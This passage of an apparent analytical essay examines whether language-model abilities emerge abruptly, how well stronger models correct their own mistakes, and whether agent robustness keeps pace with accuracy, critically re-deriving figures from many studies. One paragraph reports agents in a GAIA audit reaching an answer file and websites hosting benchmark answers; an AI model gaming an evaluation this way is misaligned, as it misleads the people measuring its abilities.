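Here N₀ and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Setting L equal to η gives the model size at which the ability appears, N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). This formula applies when models are trained on the same amount of text. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss, which helps explain why size alone doesn't reliably predict when abilities emerge.

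These results seriously challenge the claim that scoring causes all apparent thresholds. But the formula allows a score that starts at zero when the loss reaches η and then rises continuously, so the threshold could be a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Loss also falls slowly late in training, so a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss could take a large share of the training run. None of the four tasks measures self-correction directly.

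Some of the clearest examples of abrupt learning come from much smaller networks. Hong and Hong (2025) review research on "grokking" in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Other researchers first reported grokking in networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks first memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then long afterwards suddenly began to get the new ones right. Later work found that useful structures had been forming inside such networks while their test accuracy was still flat, so a sudden change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside the model.

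Hong and Hong also trained their own model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write one character at a time in the style of Shakespeare. They trained it five times with different random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), the model went from producing mostly fragments to forming short words, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Several other statistics changed at the same time in all five runs, but there was nothing unusual in the loss.

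The five runs agree, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the model normally wrote the character it assigned the highest probability, so a small change in its probabilities could change the text abruptly, much as a multiple-choice score jumps when the right option moves into first place. The average word length also rose along an S-shaped curve, which suggests a steep rise more than a break. The experiment shows that a rapid change in behaviour may not be visible in a chart of loss, though learning to form words is very different from learning to repair a mistaken argument.

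### From one training run to successive models

An ability that appears suddenly during training produces a jump between releases only if one model stops training before the ability appears and the next continues beyond that point. If every new model trains well past that point, every release already has the ability.

Suppose a developer releases four models whose success rates follow the logistic rule, all starting at one in a million and trained for 9/r, 12/r, 15/r and 18/r. Their final success rates would be 0.8%, 14%, 77% and 98.5%. If better base models raised the starting rate to one in a hundred, all four would finish above 98%, although each one's success rate would still rise rapidly during training.

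Most tests also combine many skills, which can hide a jump in any one of them. If a test drew equally on 20 skills and each new model suddenly mastered one more, scores would rise by a steady five points per release. Even within R1-Zero's training, accuracy on easier MATH problems soon levelled off at 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 55% to 90%. Overall scores or time horizons can therefore rise smoothly even if models learn individual skills abruptly.

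Developers can also pass a habit from one model to the next through training data. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models that were trained on written reasoning traces and whose base models had hardly ever used "wait", and found that 13 picked up the word. DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of example solutions before starting reinforcement learning. By 2026, all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" before their final stages of training. If the habit of checking spreads along with the word, newer models start with it and are less likely to go through a long period of little improvement. Even if self-correction did appear suddenly in an early reasoning model, its successors could inherit the habit and improve gradually.

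## Whether stronger models correct their own mistakes better

Training can teach a model to check its work, but we can't tell from this habit alone how many of its mistakes the trained model corrects. If the third view is right, stronger models should make fewer errors but be no better at recovering from them.

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the test had a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then revise it, with no hint in the prompt about what might be wrong. The models of the time could not reliably correct their reasoning, and often did worse after reviewing it.

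In 2024, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* listed this result among several negative ones, but also found that large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) could produce self-correction. The failure was therefore better evidence about those models and prompts than about language models in general.

### Correction methods compared

Later results were more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at NeurIPS, compared 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. One method, CoVe, has the model verify its own answer without outside help. It raised the average score across models from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 79.3% on MATH. Another, Reflexion, normally uses outside tools. It lowered the GSM8K average to 67.6% without them and raised it to 89.9% with them. The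 same models can therefore seem able or unable to correct themselves, depending on the method.

In a separate test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Tie and colleagues counted repairs and new errors. With CoVe, the model corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. They seem to have collected these answers from several models, so some of the mistakes may not have been Claude's own. If the same rates held for Claude's answers, they would change its accuracy as follows:

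| Dataset | Claude's accuracy before revision | ECR | EIR | Expected change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

Claude had its best rates on HotpotQA, where it would have gained almost nothing because it started so close to the break-even point.

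DeepSeek-V3 gained little from the correction methods that used no outside help. Tie and colleagues suggest that it already checks its work while answering, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct. That is plausible on GSM8K, where it scored 95.1% before correction. But on GPQA it started at 31.4%, almost the same as Claude, and improved only slightly while Claude improved a lot, so a shortage of mistakes can't explain the difference there.

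### The accuracy-correction paradox

In January 2026, Li reported that the most accurate of three models repaired the smallest share of its mistakes. DeepSeek's chat model answered 94.0% of the problems correctly and repaired five of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5 answered 66.4% correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 70.4% correctly and repaired 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair.

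DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the evidence that its repair rate differs from the other models' is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps with both of theirs. If its true repair rate had been 28%, the same as for the other two models combined, it would have repaired five or fewer errors about 12% of the time. Li also asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so the test doesn't measure EIR, and a model that changed its answers indiscriminately could have scored well.

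The evidence about depth is weaker still. Each model classified its own errors, but the models were poor at locating mistakes. GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired fewer errors when Li gave them the models' attempts to locate them as hints, because those attempts were so poor. DeepSeek attributed 44% of its errors to misreading the problem, 33% to faulty logic and 22% to calculation. Those percentages fit nine, 18 or 27 errors but not all 30, so the classification probably left some out. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 37% of Claude's, yet Claude repaired a slightly larger share of its mistakes. If calculation errors were much easier to repair, GPT-3.5 should have repaired the larger share.

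Even so, Li's explanation deserves attention, because it could produce the paradox without any difference in skill. Suppose a weak and a strong model answer the same 100 questions. Both can repair half their careless slips, and neither can repair an error that comes from a deep misunderstanding:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 30 | 2 |
| Deep errors | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | 40 | 12 |
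| Errors repaired | 15 | 1 |
| ECR | 37.5% | 8% |

The weak model's ECR is more than four times as high, although the two are equally good at repairing each kind of error. This is a selection effect. The strong model avoids most slips in its first answer, so a larger share of its remaining errors are hard to repair. In general,

ECR = (share of slips × repair rate for slips) + (share of deep errors × repair rate for deep errors).

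The same effect can hide an improvement. If the strong model repaired 80% of its slips and 10% of its deep errors, it would be better than the weak model at both, but its ECR would still be only 22%.

A falling ECR is therefore weak evidence that self-correction is getting worse. But the selection effect does little to support the threshold view, because a model working alone has to correct the errors it actually makes. In the table, the strong model gains from revision only if it changes fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, while the weak model can change up to 25%.

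### Giving every model the same mistakes

Researchers can remove this selection effect by giving every model the same errors. Silver and colleagues did this with seven models released in 2024 and early 2025. A separate model wrote the first 100 tokens of each solution, and Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or changing multiplication to division. The seven models then each continued the solution as if they had written the opening themselves.

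In one GSM8K problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. With 1.2 changed to 1.5, Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then went back to the problem's figure of 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

The table shows how often each model reached the right final answer, with and without an inserted error:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, inserted error | MATH, no inserted error | MATH, inserted error |
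|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88% | 9% | 59% | 21% |
| Nemo | 12 billion | 88% | 9% | 45% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 91% | 16% | 58% | 28% |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95% | 24% | 86% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96% | 46% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 95% | 39% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 96% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

All seven models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary GSM8K problems, but their scores ranged from 9% to 87% after an inserted error. This counts against the third view, since the models differed far more in how well they recovered than in how often they made mistakes on their own.

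Only QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 were developed as reasoning models, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still recovered from errors in about four in ten GSM8K problems. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning strengthens an ability ordinary models already have.

The link with size is less certain, because the models also differ in family, age and training. Among the ordinary models, recovery on GSM8K more than doubles between 27 and 70 billion parameters, but there is no ordinary model in between, so the results don't show whether the rise is sudden. QwQ falls in that gap, but it recovered in only 24% of GSM8K problems when it continued another model's altered text, compared with 66% when it continued its own. Silver and colleagues suspect that the other model's writing style made QwQ less likely to start checking itself.

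Inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. The overtime error contradicted a number in the question, so the model could find it by rereading the question. A mistaken belief about how to solve the problem would not contradict the numbers there.

### Mistakes that models miss in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The errors ranged from a false answer to 1 + 1 to mistakes that language models had made in solving mathematics problems. The size of the blind spot is

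1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer) / (success rate with the same error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own text.

Adding the word "Wait" right after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%, without further training. A reduction of that size would shrink a blind spot of 64.5% to about 7%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In all five ordinary instruction datasets, at least 95% of examples contained no more than one word such as "wait" or "however", while two large collections of reasoning-model output had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot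 by 76.0%.

These results are good evidence that models sometimes fail to correct their mistakes because they don't use an ability they already have. They also suggest that new training examples could make recovery from mistakes improve abruptly from one model to the next, even at the same scale. Such a jump would be a poor basis for predicting further jumps.

A test containing only errors can't show whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon right answers. This is a real risk because OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after about a quarter of correct partial solutions in Kou and colleagues' experiment.

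The blind spot also explains less about natural errors than about inserted ones. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These errors were harder than the inserted ones because they included only errors the models had already missed once. The models may have missed the other 90% or so because they lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it both times.

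### Wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers

A model that reconsiders an answer may still not find the right one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined whether a model changes its answer separately from whether the new answer is correct. They tested nine combinations of model and benchmark, using self-review, debates among three copies of the model, or both. In each of the 14 sets of results they analysed, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong.

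The models differed much more in how often they changed their answers. In debates on hard MATH problems, GPT-4.1-nano changed 13.4% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 1.3%. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that encouraging models to question their answers is not enough, because the models usually fail to produce better ones.

They count every changed answer as a detected error, however, including changes that come from chance or formatting. They also argue that extra rounds of revision can't be expected to raise accuracy while most changed answers are wrong. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another costs nothing. If a model changed 100 wrong answers and got 30 of the new ones right, 70% of its changes would end wrong, but it would have 30 more right answers than before. In debates on AIME problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy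 rose by 8.5 points. (Nilayam and colleagues think that majority voting may explain much of this gain.)

Revision lowers accuracy only when it changes right answers to wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of changes did this, but that doesn't fit their own results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its GPQA answers, it changed 126 out of about 582, and 43 of the new answers were right. At the reported rate, only two or three changes would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and accuracy would have risen by about seven points, but it fell by two points.

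For accuracy to fall that much, about 55 of the 126 changes would have had to turn right answers into wrong ones. GPT-4.1 would then have had an ECR of about 22% and an EIR of about 14%, a ratio of about 1.6, below the break-even ratio of 2. Alternatively, the scoring program may have been unable to read some revised answers, which would also have lowered the score. In either case, the 2% figure can't be combined with the reported repairs and the fall in accuracy.

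The form of the answer also affects both rates. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, and let them revise their answers for up to five rounds. Without options, the models corrected many mistakes in the first rounds but later changed a growing number of right answers to wrong ones. With options, they changed few answers in either direction, and wrong first choices usually stayed wrong. An ECR from a multiple-choice test therefore can't be compared directly with one from a test without options.

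There is some evidence that stronger models do less damage when they revise. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write short programs and then make nine edits that should not have changed what the programs did, such as removing comments. The number of working programs fell by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. If those figures are shares of the programs that worked at first, the average loss per edit was about 2% for GPT-5 Nano and 12% for Llama. A user requested the edits, so this wasn't self-correction, but a model that breaks working programs when editing them would have a similar problem when correcting itself.

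### When a repaired format looks like a repaired mistake

A model's score can rise after revision even if its reasoning hasn't changed. Most tests use a program to find the final answer in the model's text. If the model reaches its length limit before stating the answer, or states it in an unexpected format, the program marks the response wrong. If the second attempt gives the right answer in a format the program can read, the model appears to have corrected a mistake.

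Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net gain from changed answers + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable.

Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU exam questions after reviewing its answers. Of those points, 13.8 came from answers that became readable and only 0.7 from changed answers, which were counted only when both attempts were readable. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.5 points, none of them from changed answers.

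The same problem can make revision look harmful. With the researchers' original prompts, Qwen3.5-4B often ran out of space during the review, and its GSM8K score fell by 6.8 points. Lost or unreadable answers accounted for 6.5 of those points. With clearer prompts and more space, its score rose by 1.0 point. Similar problems could have contributed to some early reports that revision made models worse, although an experiment on Qwen can't show that they affected Huang and colleagues' results.

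A second attempt that makes an unreadable answer readable might also change the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of both attempts and forced the model to add a valid final answer to each, such as a single option letter. This reduced Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Across the eight tests where the most first answers were unreadable, forcing valid answers removed a median of 71% of the gap between the original gain and the gain from changed answers. Format therefore explains most of the apparent improvement, but perhaps not all of it.

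Some of the large gains on GPQA that Tie and colleagues reported may have the same cause. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Before revision, the models they tested averaged 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.9%. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, scores this far below chance suggest that many first answers were unreadable. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA might then partly reflect how they wrote their answers.

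### Following one model family

To tell a gradual trend from a jump, researchers need many models that differ in size or training but are otherwise similar. The closest of these studies to that design is Chen and colleagues' test of four sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows the share of readable answers that each changed on review, and the average effect of those changes on accuracy across the three datasets (ARC is a set of school science questions):

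| Parameters | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 17.2% | 4.5% | 19.9% | −2.0 |
| 2 billion | 7.5% | 15.5% | 7.4% | −3.3 |
| 4 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 9 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.1% | +0.1 |

The two small models often changed their answers and usually made them worse. Revision stopped being harmful between 2 and 4 billion parameters, mostly because the two larger models rarely changed their answers, not because they began to correct more errors than they introduced. The larger models did make some useful changes on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where revision added 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 9-billion one.

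The fall between 2 and 4 billion parameters looks abrupt, but four models are too few to establish that it is. Chen and colleagues note that four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so comparing the pairs cannot give a p-value below one in three. They also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, which might have changed the result.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family offers another comparison, though of only two sizes. Nilayam and colleagues report that when GPT-4.1-nano reviewed its answers to hard MATH problems and changed one, the new answer was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the full GPT-4.1. The larger model's rate was essentially no higher, as the third view predicts. But its remaining errors were probably harder, so it could still be better at correcting mistakes. The models changed only 91 and 75 answers, respectively, so both rates are uncertain by about ten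 points either way.

Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. The two models differ in both generation and size class, so the smaller blind spot could come from scale, training or both.

Tests of newer and larger models are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues had Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra review their answers. The models' scores rose by 8 to 27.5 points, but changed answers produced no net gain. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, depending on the model and dataset, so the comparison of changed answers left out a large part of each test. Neither model is a leading system from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In Liu and Meng's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points from revision, which also suggests that reviewing a finished answer does little for strong models.

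A model that gains little from reviewing its answer may still be good at self-correction. Many recent models check their work while reasoning, and the mistakes they fix then never appear in the first answer. A separate review measures only how well they fix the mistakes that remain. Inserting errors into the reasoning, as Silver and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but it requires writing part of the model's answer, which researchers can't do with many leading closed models.

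High accuracy also makes the ECR difficult to measure precisely. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors on 1,000 questions. If it corrects 30% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, enough to hide a large difference between two models. To reduce the margin to three points, researchers would need about 900 errors, which would take about 18,000 questions for this model and 90,000 for one with 99% accuracy.

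## Whether robustness keeps pace with accuracy

Models that correct few of their own mistakes could still become dependable if they reached the right answer on every run, however the question was worded. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of robustness rises with accuracy, lags behind it or catches up suddenly.

### Fifteen agents over 24 months

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), the Princeton University team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), set out to measure directly whether robustness keeps pace with accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026.

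Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the remaining 26.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term that includes consistency, which concerns repeated runs of the same task, and predictability, which concerns whether an agent's confidence matches its results. They use "robustness" only for how well an agent handles changes to the task or its surroundings. The word is used more broadly here, to cover their robustness and part of their consistency.

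To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task several times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where developers allowed it. To measure robustness, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and reformatted data, such as changing a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The robustness score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. Each agent also rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.

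Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, whereas the open web gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

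The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, which did not move together. Most agents, old and new, handled failing tools and changed formats well, but they differed much more in how well they handled paraphrases.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent's average success rate doesn't reveal whether it can repeat a success. Researchers therefore also report how often an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and how often it succeeds in all k (pass^k). If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent run, these are

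at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time = p^k.

Suppose an agent's average success rate is 90%. If it has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, it will solve only 43% of tasks eight times in a row, but almost all of them at least once in eight attempts. If it instead solves 90% of the tasks every time and the rest never, both figures are 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, because people can find out which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

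Rabanser and colleagues summarise repeated runs in a single score called outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, the task scores

(2p̂ − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until outside readers noticed the error.)

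An agent that always fails a task gets an outcome consistency score of 1 on it, the same as an agent that always solves it. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of tasks and still tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with agents that solved 68.5% to 79.2%. Consistency could therefore stay flat over time even as agents went from failing most tasks to solving most of them.

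The τ-bench scores show how much this matters. They fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores one ninth, so the consistency score reveals how many such tasks there were. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829, in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*, corresponds to five mixed tasks out of 26. Its accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 runs, which means that it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. The table applies the same calculation to the scores in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and, for two Gemini models, in Princeton University's *Provider* results for Google:

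| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 10–12 | 8 | 6–8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

Outcome consistency rose by 0.07 between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 had two fewer tasks with a mix of successes and failures. That difference could easily be luck. But Claude 3 Haiku solved eight to ten tasks at least once and at most three of them every time, while GPT-5.5 solved 23 or 24 at least once and 18 or 19 of them every time. Successes were therefore much more likely to repeat with GPT-5.5, even though the number of unpredictable tasks barely changed.

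### Steadier answers and less steady methods

Part of the lag in reliability comes from measures that don't depend on whether answers are right. The consistency score also reflects whether an agent takes the same kinds of steps in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and computation. From Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash and from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency rose by 0.10 to 0.13 on both benchmarks, but overall consistency rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. This was partly because the newer agents' steps were no more consistent than the older agents', and often less so.

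An airline that audits its agents may want them to follow a fixed procedure. But when a question has one right answer, varying the steps does no harm if the agent always reaches that answer, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that such variety can even help. When consistency is measured only by results, the Gemini models became more consistent as they became more accurate.

GPT-5.5 shows that a more accurate model can be less consistent. On GAIA it solved 62.8% of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.60, well below the 0.73 of the older and less accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Princeton University's *Agent* results, its overall consistency was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, so a model's consistency can also depend on the kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to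 run because they have more ways to approach a task.

The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it can rise even if an agent gets no better at knowing its own limits. In the published results, it equals 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a gap of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy.

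Gemini 3.5 Flash's predictability was nearly equal to its accuracy, at 0.80 and 79.2% on GAIA and 0.82 and 80.8% on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on τ-bench were also close, with a predictability of 0.60 and an accuracy of 59.0%. The apparent gain in predictability from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore almost entirely the gain in accuracy counted again.

Discrimination is a better measure of self-knowledge. It is the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that can't tell successes from failures scores about 0.5, and it needs this ability to decide which of its answers to check. Across the 15 models, discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for 3.5 Flash, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.76.

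### Points lost and errors multiplied

Even when researchers agree on what to test, whether robustness seems to keep pace with accuracy can depend on how they measure it. Suppose that rewording the questions lowers an older model's accuracy from 80% to 70% and a newer model's from 97% to 94%. The newer model looks more robust because it loses only three points, compared with ten for the older model. But its error rate doubles, from 3% to 6%, while the older model's rises by half, from 20% to 30%.

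A third measure is the odds of success, the number of successes per failure. The older model's odds fall from 4 to 2.3, a factor of 1.7, and the newer model's fall from 32 to 16, a factor of 2.1.

The Gemini results show the same conflict in real data. This table gives the accuracy on reworded tasks implied by the scores in Princeton University's results for Google, which are rounded, so the figures are approximate:

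| Test and model | Original wording | Reworded | Points lost | Errors multiplied by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 32.2% | 14.5 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| GAIA, 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 69.7% | 9.5 | 1.46 | 1.7 |
| GAIA, 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 43.1% | 9.4 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| GAIA, 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 65.5% | 10.7 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| τ-bench, 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 49.0% | 10.0 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
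| τ-bench, 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 74.3% | 6.5 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| τ-bench, 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 56.7% | 15.1 | 1.53 | 1.9 |
| τ-bench, 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 69.0% | 13.1 | 1.73 | 2.1 |

Rabanser and colleagues score robustness by the share of its accuracy a model keeps after rewording, and the newer model kept a larger share in all four comparisons. But rewording also multiplied the newer model's errors by a larger factor than the older model's in all four. The newer model lost fewer percentage points of accuracy in three comparisons and more in the fourth.

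The first two measures are both biased by a model's starting accuracy. Measuring how many times errors multiply can make accurate models look less robust. A model that starts at 97% could multiply its errors by 33, while one that starts at 47% can't double them, because it already fails more than half the time. The share of accuracy kept favors accurate models instead. If two models each make five more errors per 100 questions, one that started at 50% keeps 90% of its accuracy and one that started at 95% keeps almost 95%.

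Odds treat successes and failures alike. They also suit METR's logistic curve for time horizons, on which each doubling of task length divides a model's odds of success by a constant factor that differs between models. Measured in odds, the loss from rewording shrank in one GAIA comparison, grew in the other and changed little on τ-bench. So the newer Gemini models seem to have improved about as fast on the reworded tasks as on the originals, though τ-bench has too few tasks to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

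The right measure for someone using the model depends on how mistakes affect them. A company that handles 1,000 requests and pays for each mistake should use the difference in percentage points, which gives the number of extra mistakes. A company with just enough staff to fix the usual number of mistakes should use the ratio, because a doubling will overwhelm the staff however rare mistakes were before.

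### Altered problems, memory and faulty questions

A model that scores lower on altered problems is not necessarily fragile. *GSM-Symbolic* gave school arithmetic problems new names and numbers, and Gemma2-9B scored about 12 points higher on the best of its 50 versions of the 100 questions than on the worst. But a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would have an average gap of about 18 points by luck alone. The spread shows that Gemma2-9B sometimes solved a problem and sometimes failed one just like it, but not that some versions were harder for it than others.

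A drop from the original problems to the new versions is stronger evidence, but memorisation can cause it too. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems it has never seen and has memorised the answers to 30% of a published test. It scores 86% on the original test and 80% on the altered one. The model does as well on the altered problems as on any other new ones, so the six-point drop exists only because memorised answers raised the first score. Researchers can check for this by writing fresh problems of the same difficulty. If the model scores 80% on those, memorisation explains the drop, but if it scores 86%, the alteration itself caused it.

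An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers without having memorised them. In an audit of their GAIA set-up, Princeton University researchers found that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents had gone straight to websites that host the questions and answers. The researchers fixed these leaks before publishing the final results. Such a leak could make an agent look both more accurate and more fragile than it is, because searching for a question's exact words may lead to the answer while searching for a paraphrase may not.

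Faulty variants distort the results of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose that 3% of the altered questions have lost a necessary detail or have the wrong answer in the key, and that the changes don't otherwise affect a model's accuracy. A model that starts at 97% falls to about 94%, so its errors roughly double, as in the example of the newer model above. A model that starts at 80% falls to 77.6%, so its errors grow by only 12%. As models approach perfect scores, mistakes in the test may account for a growing share of their apparent fragility.

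Faulty tasks are common enough to affect benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full τ-bench airline set, which includes faulty tasks, and 71.8% on the 26 verified tasks. Some of the difference may come from the removed tasks being harder, but Rabanser and colleagues saw accuracy rise for every agent. GPT-4o wrote their paraphrases, so some may have changed a task's meaning, which would make every agent look more sensitive to wording than it is.

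Later tests of altered problems have controlled for some of these alternatives. When Długosz and colleagues re-tested models on the *GSM-Symbolic* problems, most showed no significant change, so there is little evidence that new numbers alone are still a widespread problem.

Irrelevant details have been a more persistent source of failure. Llama-3.3-70B's failures in Qu and Gomes's test can't come from harder arithmetic or a memorised original, because the model solved the same problems when a neutral clause replaced the distracting one. Irrelevant details also lowered the accuracy of stronger models in *BanglaMATH*. Both tests used models older than the newest ones in HAL. HAL provides little evidence on whether those newer models have the same weakness, because Rabanser and colleagues reserved irrelevant context for their most severe setting and ran the tests on the medium one.

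Current models still show a clear weakness when tasks are reworded. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost 11 points and GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues propose that a paraphrase can lead an agent to run different web searches on GAIA, while on τ-bench the agent still uses the same few tools. That explanation fits GPT-5.5, which lost nothing on τ-bench, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost slightly more there than on GAIA.

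### How a lag can close quickly

It is tempting to think that accuracy will take care of the problem, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that two agents with the same lower accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. Their reply is correct for the agents they tested, but the room for such differences narrows well before 100%. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its rate of eight successes in a row changes with accuracy as follows:

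| Average success rate | Eight successes in a row | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50 |
| 74% | 9% | 65 |
| 90% | 43% | 47 |
| 95% | 66% | 29 |
| 99% | 92% | 7 |

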